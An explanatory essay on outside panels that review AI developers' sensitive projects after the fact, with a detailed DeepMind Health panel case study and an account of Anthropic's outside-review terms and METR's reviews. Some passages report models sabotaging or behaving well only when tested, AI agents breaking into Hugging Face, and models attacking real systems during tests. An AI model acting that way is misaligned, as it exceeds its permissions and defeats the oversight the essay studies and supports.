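# Outside boards that review an AI developer's sensitive projects after the fact: membership, access and staffing

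## What an after-the-fact review body is

Companies that build advanced AI systems do part of their work in secret. They run new models internally for months before releasing them, test how useful those models would be to weapon makers and hackers, and sign contracts with private terms. Some let a small group of outsiders examine part of this work after it is done. The outsiders have no vote on the work itself, but they read documents, question staff and report on whether the company behaved as it should have, or as it said it would.

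The practice is new in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises outside comment on its periodic risk reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews and calls the effort an experiment.

### The terms

A review body is a small group of outsiders that examines and reports on the conduct of a developer, the company that builds the AI system. One example is the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, the health division of a Google-owned AI company, between 2016 and 2018.

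Post-hoc review means examining an action after someone has taken it, with no power to approve it beforehand. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report and the resulting deployment plans, and outside reviewers then have 30 days to comment in public. A sensitive project is work that the developer keeps from the public, and often from most of its own staff, for security, safety, legal or trade-secret reasons. An example is a model that already does research inside the company but that no customer has heard of.

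A secondee is a person on loan to the review body who stays employed by the lending organisation and expects to return to it. For example, a safety engineer might spend six months drafting the body's report on her own employer and then return to her old role there.

Independence has two senses. Independence in fact is freedom from pressures that would change a reviewer's findings. A testing firm that would go out of business if AI companies stopped hiring it lacks that freedom, and Anthropic's policy rules out such reviewers. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the findings. *OpenAI founds independent body* (2024), an article on the German news site heise online, raised this kind of doubt about a safety committee at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because every member also sat on the company's board.

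### Neighbouring checks

That OpenAI committee is also an example of approval before release. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the committee and the full board can together delay a new model until the company has dealt with safety concerns. A reviewer who finds the same concerns after the fact can only describe them.

Internal audit is the developer's own inspection service. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that gives independent assurance about a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board of directors.

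A regulator has legal authority. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, reports that no systematic evaluation of the model preceded the order. The people who can stop a developer do not always know its work closely. Legal scrutiny can also come after the event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

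Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both began using them in autumn 2026.

| Check | Who appoints | When they look | What they see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact review body | Usually the developer, sometimes through a trust or a selection committee | After the action, often on a fixed cycle | What the developer hands over, plus what members find out for themselves | Nothing by law; a contract may oblige the developer to reply or comply |
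| Approval before release | The developer's directors, or the state where a law provides for it | Before the action | The file on the pending decision | A delay or a refusal |
| Internal audit | The developer | Through the year, to a plan that the directors approve | In principle, everything | Nothing directly; the directors can order changes |
| Regulator with legal powers | The state | Before or after, as the law allows | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Documents, penalties, withdrawal of a product |
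| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement with an outside organisation | While the work is going on | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | Nothing by law; they can publish within agreed limits |

Real arrangements can fit more than one of these rows. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram, reviews decisions after Meta has made them, but its rulings on individual posts bind the company. By contrast, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal for how an AI company should police its government contracts, describes a Review Body that can neither approve nor block a contract. A supermajority of its members can take concerns to the company's board. If the chief executive refuses to act on a finding of non-compliance that the majority stands by, the only sanction is embarrassment in front of employees, because an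 annual report to staff includes a running count of such refusals.

### Why developers offer it and outsiders ask for it

Secrecy is the reason developers give most openly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company was explaining why it had let evaluators in, but the same reasoning applies to a panel, because a few people under a duty of confidence can read material that the company cannot publish.

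The other attractions are easier to infer from the terms of these arrangements than to find in a company's own words. One is speed, since a review after the fact doesn't delay the project. Another is cost, since a board that meets a few times a year doesn't need full-time experts, who are scarce and expensive. A third is control over publication. The developer usually drafts the confidentiality terms and decides what to redact from a document before the reviewer or the public sees it. The degree of control varies a good deal. Anthropic's policy forbids its reviewers to disclose confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish criticism, including criticism of the redactions.

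*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency cannot establish whether a developer is trustworthy, because many key details are confidential, often should stay confidential, and take expert judgement to interpret. It notes that other industries use independent auditors, who study private information and publish conclusions that the public can rely on. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote such audits, says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that AI companies should not evaluate their own work.

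I would not read this as an argument for a panel in particular, because it supports an auditor or a regulator just as well.

After-the-fact review means the public has to trust the reviewers instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the reviewers have different interests from the developer and can see nearly as much as the developer can.

### What is known about designing one

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the fullest guide to the choices involved, though it covers more than after-the-fact review. It defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Such a board might also advise the directors, oversee model releases or take reports from whistleblowers. The paper organises the design around five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it,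 how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has.

Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off in the choice of legal form. An internal board, made up of employees, can get information easily because its members know the company and the people in it. But management can dissolve it at will, and members who give unwelcome advice have little protection. An external board is more independent and can hold the company to its decisions by contract, though a breach leads at worst to liability under that contract. It also takes longer to understand the company and depends on public information and what the company chooses to share. Because a strong external board would be independent, Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one.

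Two outside boards collapsed because of decisions by the companies that set them up, not because of poor analysis by their members. Google shut down its external advisory council on AI in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of the people it had appointed. Axon, which makes police equipment, had kept an ethics board for three years when it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Because the company could bypass the board, the members' strongest available protest was to resign, and nine of the eleven did.

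Schuett and colleagues conclude from cases like these that an ethics board is best seen as an extra "layer of defense". They say that most such boards support or duplicate work that others in the company already do, and that the duplication is worth having when the stakes are high. They also say a board could do harm, because other teams may assess risks less carefully if they count on the board to catch mistakes. They reason from a handful of examples and did not measure whether companies with boards behave better than those without.

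CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, identifies conflicts of interest and a shortage of qualified experts as the weak points of outside review boards. These problems are probably linked, since many experts in advanced AI work for developers, have worked for them, or hope to.

### Three views of its value

Supporters think a small board that meets periodically is a useful check even without a regulator's powers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) come closest to a full defence in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that law will always lag behind the technology and that AI companies should set up independent bodies to fill the gap. Their evidence is Meta's board, which has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations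 in whole or in part.

Both writers sit on that board, and they recommend a body with irrevocable funding, members whom the company could remove only for cause, and the power to make some binding decisions. Meta's board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million when Schuett and colleagues described it, so its record is little evidence of what five people could do in four meetings a year.

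Sceptics think such a board mainly lends the developer credibility. The usual term is "ethics washing", which Schuett and colleagues apply to companies that use ethical principles mainly for public relations. The sharpest recent complaints are about embedded evaluators, who see more than a periodic board does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that whatever they don't have time to examine is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He still called the arrangement a real step. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thezvi reports a stronger criticism of OpenAI's scheme from three safety researchers the company had dismissed, who believe its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants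 hidden. The three have inside knowledge of the company but also a grievance against it.

If these objections hold for people who spend months in the building, they should hold more strongly for people who only visit. A decent reply is that a board does not have to cover everything if it picks its own cases and the developer cannot predict which ones. Krell's point about sampling then depends on who chooses the sample.

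Others accept after-the-fact review only as a supplement to scrutiny that is continuous or has legal force. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is itself becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A review body could examine those earlier stages, but only after the damage was done, and it would depend on whatever records the developer had kept.

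The case for legal force rests on the concern, raised by Third Way, that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). Yoshino and Lemos also support legislation, which they call "necessary, but insufficient". The remaining dispute is over how much a board is worth on its own, before such a law exists or where it does not apply.

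The form of an after-the-fact review body depends on how its founders handle five tasks. They must first choose what the body reviews, because that determines what expertise it needs. They then choose the members, who should be in place early enough to bargain over the third task, access to documents and people. Once access is secure, the body needs a secretariat to gather evidence, prepare meetings and draft reports, since the members have other jobs. The last task is to ensure that the findings have an effect, which is best settled before there are any findings, while the developer does not yet know what they will be.

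## A complete case: the DeepMind Health panel, 2016 to 2018

The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health faced all five of these tasks, and its members wrote openly about most of them. It met four times a year, published two annual reports on work the company had already done, and ended when Google took over the division it reviewed.

In July 2015 DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), on an app called Streams. The app alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill and has few early symptoms. DeepMind opened a health division in February 2016 and announced an outside panel at the same time. In April, New Scientist revealed how much patient data the company was receiving. The invitations to panel members went out in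 June, according to the Science Media Centre's notice to journalists, *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*. DeepMind therefore announced the panel before the controversy, though the members may have joined during it.

### Terms and money

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the nine members himself. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), he wrote that he listed the fields he wanted covered and then looked for leading people in each who "did not hold back". He wrote that he had known none of them beforehand. The members said only that none had worked with him and that many had never met him. They included a venture capitalist, senior doctors and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the others elected as chair. Each member declared outside interests in a published register.

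The members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, and they could speak to the press whenever they liked. Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing" on this point. The panel read unredacted contracts, questioned staff and sent its own experts into the data centre. Huppert later recalled in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that only confidential patient data was off limits. The panel set its own agenda. Its only duty was to publish a report each year, and DeepMind had no say over the text.

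DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind covered the excess. The company assured members that the funding would be "an ongoing commitment". Members accepted travel expenses but no pay, as a sign of independence. After a year they called this unsustainable, because people could not do enough of the work unless an employer was willing to donate their time.

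The panel's members said they could not do the technical checks themselves, so they needed the budget to hire experts. To test security, they asked three firms for quotes and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the Streams app, its connections to other systems, the servers and the data centre. They found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve and a study by the consultancy Hu-Tech of how easily clinicians could use Streams. Hospital specialists assessed the medical value of three projects, and Simon Denegri, a national director for patient involvement in research, reviewed how the company worked with patients. DeepMind paid for all of this, but the panel chose the experts and wrote their instructions.

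Few companies would have agreed to the security audit. Huppert recalls that when he asked Microsoft Health whether it would accept a similar audit, the company said it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure.

### The Royal Free data

The panel called the hospital's patient data the most important question before it. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test Streams. The campaign group medConfidential complained to regulators in June 2016. In May 2017 the press obtained a letter from Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of patient records. She had concluded that DeepMind received the data on an inappropriate legal basis, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017).

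The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had broken that law. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports breaches of at least four principles of the Data Protection Act 1998. The hospital had not adequately told patients about the test, and the Commissioner was not satisfied that it had a legal ground for using their records without consent. She did not fine the hospital, but it signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit.

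The panel published its report two days later and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Mills & Reeve had found no evidence that DeepMind had breached patients' confidence or its contracts with the hospital. Any remaining legal issues, the panel wrote, were matters for the Royal Free, and "we will not comment further on them". The panel's only stated concern about the transfer was that the original agreement, which DeepMind and the hospital had since replaced, lacked clarity.

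The Commissioner asked whether anyone had used the patients' data unlawfully, and the panel asked whether DeepMind had broken the law. Their answers differed because data protection law separates a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The Commissioner and the panel's lawyers agreed that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind the processor. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* explains that only a controller was liable under the law of the time. European rules that took effect in 2018 made processors liable as well, so the same advice would be less reassuring to a company today.

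The panel's legal answer was probably right, but it was narrow given that its members had written that DeepMind should meet higher standards than other companies because of its link to Google. A data processor can follow its instructions and still ask whether the patients know what is happening. The panel said it had no role in reviewing the hospital and had not discussed the matter with it, but it could still have asked DeepMind why the company had accepted so many records for a test.

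DeepMind was more critical of itself. In a statement after the ruling, Suleyman and the division's clinical lead, Dominic King, said they had been wrong to think of their work as technology for clinicians and not as something accountable to patients and the public.

medConfidential's coordinator, Phil Booth, accused the panel of sparing DeepMind by not looking at anything the company had done wrong. The group had brought the original complaint, so it was hardly neutral, and the charge is too broad, since the panel did criticise how DeepMind dealt with the public. But medConfidential also published an email that is harder to dismiss. In July 2016, a month after the complaint and a year before the panel reported, Huppert wrote to the group on the panel's behalf that DeepMind had so far been honest and that the panel believed it would stay within the law. He may have been right about the company.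 Even so, vouching for it at the start of the inquiry damaged the panel's independence in appearance, and the later finding in DeepMind's favour was less persuasive as a result.

The hospital's audit, by the law firm Linklaters, was published in June 2018 and found the current use of Streams lawful. The panel wrote that this agreed with its own legal advice from Mills & Reeve, but the two firms' work overlapped little. Linklaters examined the hospital's use of the app and, as medConfidential pointed out, excluded events before its appointment. Mills & Reeve had advised on DeepMind's part in the original transfer. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*, the Commissioner's deputy would not endorse the audit and reserved his office's position on medical confidentiality.

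### How well the members understood the work

At the press briefing for the first report, a journalist asked about the use of AI on the health data. Eileen Burbidge, the venture capitalist on the panel, replied that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. DeepMind had always said that the app used none, and a company representative contacted Quartz afterwards to say that Burbidge may have misspoken. Quartz took this as a sign that even an experienced member, after a year of privileged access, had not established where DeepMind used AI.

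This reads too much into one answer. The panel's written report, published the same week, correctly states that Streams did not yet use machine learning but might later, so at least some members knew the facts.

Quartz also reported a more damaging exchange. Huppert said his "interpretation" was that DeepMind had first intended to apply AI to NHS data and had stepped back when it found the data in poor condition. When Quartz asked further, Burbidge replied for the panel that it had not discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free had changed. Yet the public's main worry was what a Google company wanted with 1.6 million medical records. The panel was free to ask about this, and DeepMind had promised to answer, so the gap came from the panel's choice of questions, not from limits on its access.

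Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, told Quartz that the panel needed a data protection specialist, as none of its nine members had that background. The panel had hired a lawyer with that expertise, but he answered only the four questions it gave him. A specialist on the panel might have noticed other questions it should have asked.

### Recommendations and replies

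DeepMind answered the first report point by point in *Independent Reviewers*, published the same month. The second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) revisited most of the same points. The table lists the main recommendations, the company's replies, and where each recommendation stood a year later.

| Recommendation, July 2017 | DeepMind's reply, July 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
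|---|---|---|
| Act on the Information Commissioner's recommendations | Welcomed the ruling; should have involved patients much earlier | Had helped the hospital respond and hired a new lead on information governance |
| Publish all public-sector contracts with few or no redactions | Agreed for all NHS contracts | Contracts with further hospital trusts online |
| Fix the security vulnerabilities | Agreed, but saw no material risk in the medium-severity one | Some fixes complete, others still planned |
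| Consult doctors' professional bodies early | Had already met many of them and set up a health advisory board | More meetings, and an outside expert in charge of evaluating Streams |
| Write a public engagement strategy urgently | Two patient events and a clearer website | Much better work with patients, but no coherent plan and little on the link with Google |
| Consider the effects on performance management, lawsuits and staffing | Streams was no different from existing systems that time-stamp staff actions | Streams not designed to manage performance or plan staffing; logs available for legal cases |
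| Consider infection risks from devices on wards | Already covered in the instructions for staff | A matter for the hospitals, which DeepMind had alerted |
| Formalise appointments, terms of office and pay | Agreed, with written terms promised by October 2017 | New terms agreed, with DeepMind deciding on appointments |

The clearest results came from the detailed work on the app. They were modest changes, but they mattered because a missed alert could harm a patient. Hu-Tech had recommended a warning for clinicians who lose their phone signal, and DeepMind built one. The consultants also questioned a button that asked clinicians whether they would see a patient, because a yes or no answer could be ambiguous. DeepMind replaced it with three options, one of which keeps the alert in the inbox until someone deals with it.

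The panel was less careful in following up on security. In 2018 it wrote that DeepMind had "now dealt with these issues", directly below a company reply that described several fixes as planned and one as blocked until outside software was changed. The panel then decided against another security audit that year.

### The second report and the new terms

In its second year, the panel tried to judge the company against a fixed standard instead of reacting to events. It wrote twelve principles for health technology companies, covering privacy, security, evidence, fair competition, tax and reasonable profit. DeepMind agreed to be judged by them and to assess itself against each one every year. Its first self-assessment shows the limits of this method. One principle called for public-sector contracts to be open-book as far as possible, meaning that the customer can see the supplier's costs. DeepMind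 replied that it would charge a fair fee and tie payments to results where possible, but did not mention opening its books.

The most important part of the report concerned Alphabet, which owns both DeepMind and Google. The panel asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's voluntary promises if Alphabet told it to break them, or if its managers left. The law and the hospital contracts would still apply, but much of what the panel had praised went beyond what they required. The panel recommended that DeepMind publish its business model, specify what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet, and find ways to make its promises outlast a change of leadership or a decision by Alphabet.

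King (2018) replied on 15 June in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. He wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. On data, he wrote that the hospitals were in control and that contracts bound DeepMind to follow their instructions. He did not say how the company would stop its owner from overriding its voluntary promises.

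The panel was also poorly placed to investigate Alphabet, which had the power to close the panel. Members were not bound by confidentiality clauses, so they could speak freely about DeepMind, and this did more for the panel's credibility than any other term. But Huppert writes that it also meant nobody could tell them about Alphabet-level matters that required a non-disclosure agreement.

Meanwhile, the panel's terms had changed. Members could now receive £6,157 a year, the rate for an NHS non-executive director, if they attended at least three of the four annual meetings. For nine people this comes to about £55,400, more than the panel's original budget. When the panel discussed pay in 2017, it had said that if DeepMind paid members, they should be chosen more independently. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society had suggested open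 applications. Under the new terms, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate candidates, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything members planned to publish outside the annual report, so that it could respond.

The panel accepted all of this. The five days' notice did not give DeepMind a veto, and DeepMind had chosen the first nine members without consulting anyone. But members were now paid, their appointments were still not independent of DeepMind, and they had given up some of their freedom to speak immediately.

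### How the panel ended

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In the announcement, *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) describe the benefits of Google's scale and promise that hospitals will keep control of their data, but do not mention the panel.

The plan to close the panel became public through the press. A Financial Times article, reprinted as BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent review panel*, cites a person close to the situation who said the company would wind up the panel. A company spokesperson said the panel had governed DeepMind Health as a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that DeepMind confirmed the panel's closure,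 at least in its existing form.

The decision was therefore the company's, though none of these accounts names the executive responsible or makes clear whether the order came from DeepMind or Google. They also don't mention the panel voting or being consulted. Huppert, who had stepped down as chair that summer, attributes the end to an internal reorganisation and does not say the members had a choice. The panel's assurance of ongoing funding had lasted sixteen months. The panel had apparently expected to continue, since it had just brought in three new members and planned to assess DeepMind against its principles every year.

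The spokesperson's reason is weak. A panel focused on Britain might well not suit a worldwide business, but the company could have widened the panel's membership or set up a successor. Huppert writes that neither DeepMind's research group nor Google Health, which took over the applied work, has used an equivalent approach.

The move also tested DeepMind's repeated promise, which had worried the panel, that it would never connect patient data to Google accounts or services. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University and a long-standing critic of the project, told the Financial Times that such a promise was meaningless "without a contractual back-up". Huppert said he was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals still controlled it. Although they disagreed, both relied on what the contracts could enforce.

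Huppert's verdict on the panel is "a mixed bag". He believes that it improved how DeepMind Health worked but did not show the public that the company was trustworthy, partly because the panel had too little time and too low a profile. The two reports support the first claim. DeepMind changed its app, published contracts and did much more to involve patients, although the Commissioner's investigation and the press were also putting pressure on it to change.

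DeepMind was able to end the panel without breaking any of its terms. The terms covered access, speech and money, but not how long the panel would last or what would happen if the division was transferred. The hospital contracts survived the move to Google because the hospitals could hold Google to them. The panel's arrangement was with DeepMind alone, so no outsider had the right to insist that it continue.

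## Deciding what is reviewed and how often

The DeepMind panel could examine anything it liked but never asked how the company's plans for the Royal Free data had changed. Most review bodies have less freedom. Before they can examine anything, someone has to label projects as sensitive, keep a full list of them and choose which ones to review. A developer that does all of this itself can shape the findings without interfering in the review.

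### Who keeps the list

The developer nearly always decides which projects count as sensitive, because outsiders don't know that the projects exist. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that the public can use, but includes an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it could pose risks well beyond those of the models in earlier reports, either by automating research or through misalignment (acting against its makers' intentions). Whatever it decides, Anthropic must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

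A list can also be incomplete by accident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test those models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no one received an alert. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were off, and now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer working from that report would have had no reason to ask about those platforms.

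A review body can check the list against records that the developer keeps for other reasons, such as records of budgets, computing time, contracts and staff assignments. The developer should have to explain any project that appears in these records but not on the list. Anthropic plans to keep a central log of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search it for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. This log would also be an excellent check on the list, but the policy does not mention giving it to outside reviewers, who receive the Risk Report and some answers to follow-up questions.

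Employees can also notice omissions. Until July, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Report. The company now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because it is growing and considers some of the material too sensitive to share so widely. The change may be sensible for security, but it means fewer people can tell a reviewer that something is missing.

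### Who picks the cases

Cases can reach a review body in four main ways, and a determined developer can evade each of them.

| Who or what picks the cases | How the developer can evade it | What makes evasion harder |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Offers its best-handled work | A list of everything it did not offer |
| A fixed trigger, such as a capability threshold | Reads the threshold narrowly, splits a project to stay below it, or rewrites the rule | An outsider who decides whether a project meets the trigger |
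| A random sample | Leaves actions off the list, or pads the list with trivial ones | Checks against other records, and a set definition of what counts as one action |
| The review body | Tells it too little to arouse suspicion | Confidential contact with staff, and members who know what to look for |

The developer's staff know where the difficult cases are, so a company that sincerely wants advice may pick good cases for review. But a reviewer who sees only those cases can't tell whether the company chose them candidly or to make itself look good.

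A fixed trigger for review commits the developer before it knows which projects will qualify, but the commitment is weaker if the developer can change the trigger. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

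Anthropic says the change tracks the real threat better, and it may be right. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He expects any leading AI company to find a way round a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short. If he is right, the thresholds mainly guide the company's judgement, and a review body that uses them to select its cases also depends on that judgement.

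A failure at another company is also a useful trigger for a review, because the developer can't control when it happens. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar concerns security tests in which the company's models attacked real systems. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. After every such disclosure, a review body could ask whether the developer has looked for the same problem.

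Letting the body choose its own cases is the hardest method to manipulate directly, but members can only ask about things they know or suspect. A sensible arrangement would therefore have the body review every case that meets a trigger, choose most of the others itself, and draw a few at random from parts of the company that nobody suspects.

### Anthropic's terms for outside review

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

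A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic must see capabilities advancing, or expect them to advance, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

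Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If improvements in hardware and algorithms normally multiply the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

The July version also settled a disputed case, in which AI tools make research far faster than it would be without them but other obstacles grow at the same pace, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend gives no strong reason to expect further acceleration. The definition fits the runaway progress the company worries about most, but it also means AI could do most of Anthropic's research without triggering an outside review.

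The Next Web reports that Anthropic described its research in August as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. It also reports that the company's clearest tests no longer detect improvements, so it has to rely more on opinion. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its history of the policy that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

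A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of only the public version cannot judge whether to agree with the report. The decision belongs to the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board of directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors. The wording suggests that any one of them can decide alone.

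The combination leaves a gap, since Anthropic can redact a report heavily without an outside review as long as it concludes that its models are not highly capable. For the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and messages and had it check part of the draft for omissions. In a critique that Anthropic published and called fair, the model ranked one incident, which Anthropic had redacted in full, among the most informative about whether the models were aligned. An AI model's opinion of its developer's report is weak evidence, but a human reviewer with access to the incident could have settled whether it was that informative.

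The Trust can close this gap by requesting an outside review of any Risk Report, or part of one, whether or not the report meets the two conditions. It has had this power since April 2026, and the review may be public or private. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thezvi writes that in its place he would at least request one next time. The power is valuable because the company cannot refuse under its own policy, but the trustees learn about the company's work largely from the company's briefings, so they could easily miss the report that most needs a review.

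Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and a good understanding of how such tests can give misleading results, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. They also need reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company. The people doing the review and their superiors must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

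The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it would like the whole outside review to take place before the board's and may require this later. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree with it, and they recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of the redacted material is relevant to their disagreements. Anthropic can divide the report among reviewers by subject, provided that at least one of them sees each part.

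In a separate review about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural promises. The terms exclude whether its decisions were right. In a 2024 internal check, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A procedural reviewer would notice the late tests but could easily pass a report that was on time and left out the contractor platforms.

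### What outside reviewers have found

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, beginning with a trial. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means acting independently in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting the training of a future model.

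In March 2026 METR reviewed the same argument for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it finds some of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence depends partly on people having used the model for several weeks without a major incident. A late review has the advantage of this kind of evidence, which is only available after release, but if the model had been dangerous, those weeks of use would have exposed people to harm.

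The most critical review came in May. METR (2026) examined the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic argued there that models able to automate research in any field posed a very low risk of catastrophe, based partly on a survey of how the company used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. It had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". A larger problem was that Anthropic focused on full automation and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

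METR wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic prepared changes to the report during the review, and METR published a second assessment that took them into account.

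This is a good example of what outside review can do. METR found a counting error, a weak survey and a gap in the reasoning, and said so publicly while agreeing with the conclusion. But it was judging an argument Anthropic had written about risks Anthropic had decided to discuss. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has also reviewed a recent Risk Report, and a specialist in biological threats seems more likely than METR to ask where the filters were running. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

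METR also tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, making its own assessment of the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more editorial independence than in its earlier work. An assessor who assesses the risks from scratch can include one that the developer never considered. METR recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic assessments of this kind.

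### What a small sample can catch

Even with a complete list of a developer's sensitive actions, a small review body can examine only a fraction of them. Suppose a hypothetical developer takes 200 such actions in a quarter, two of them are faulty, and the body picks ten at random to review.

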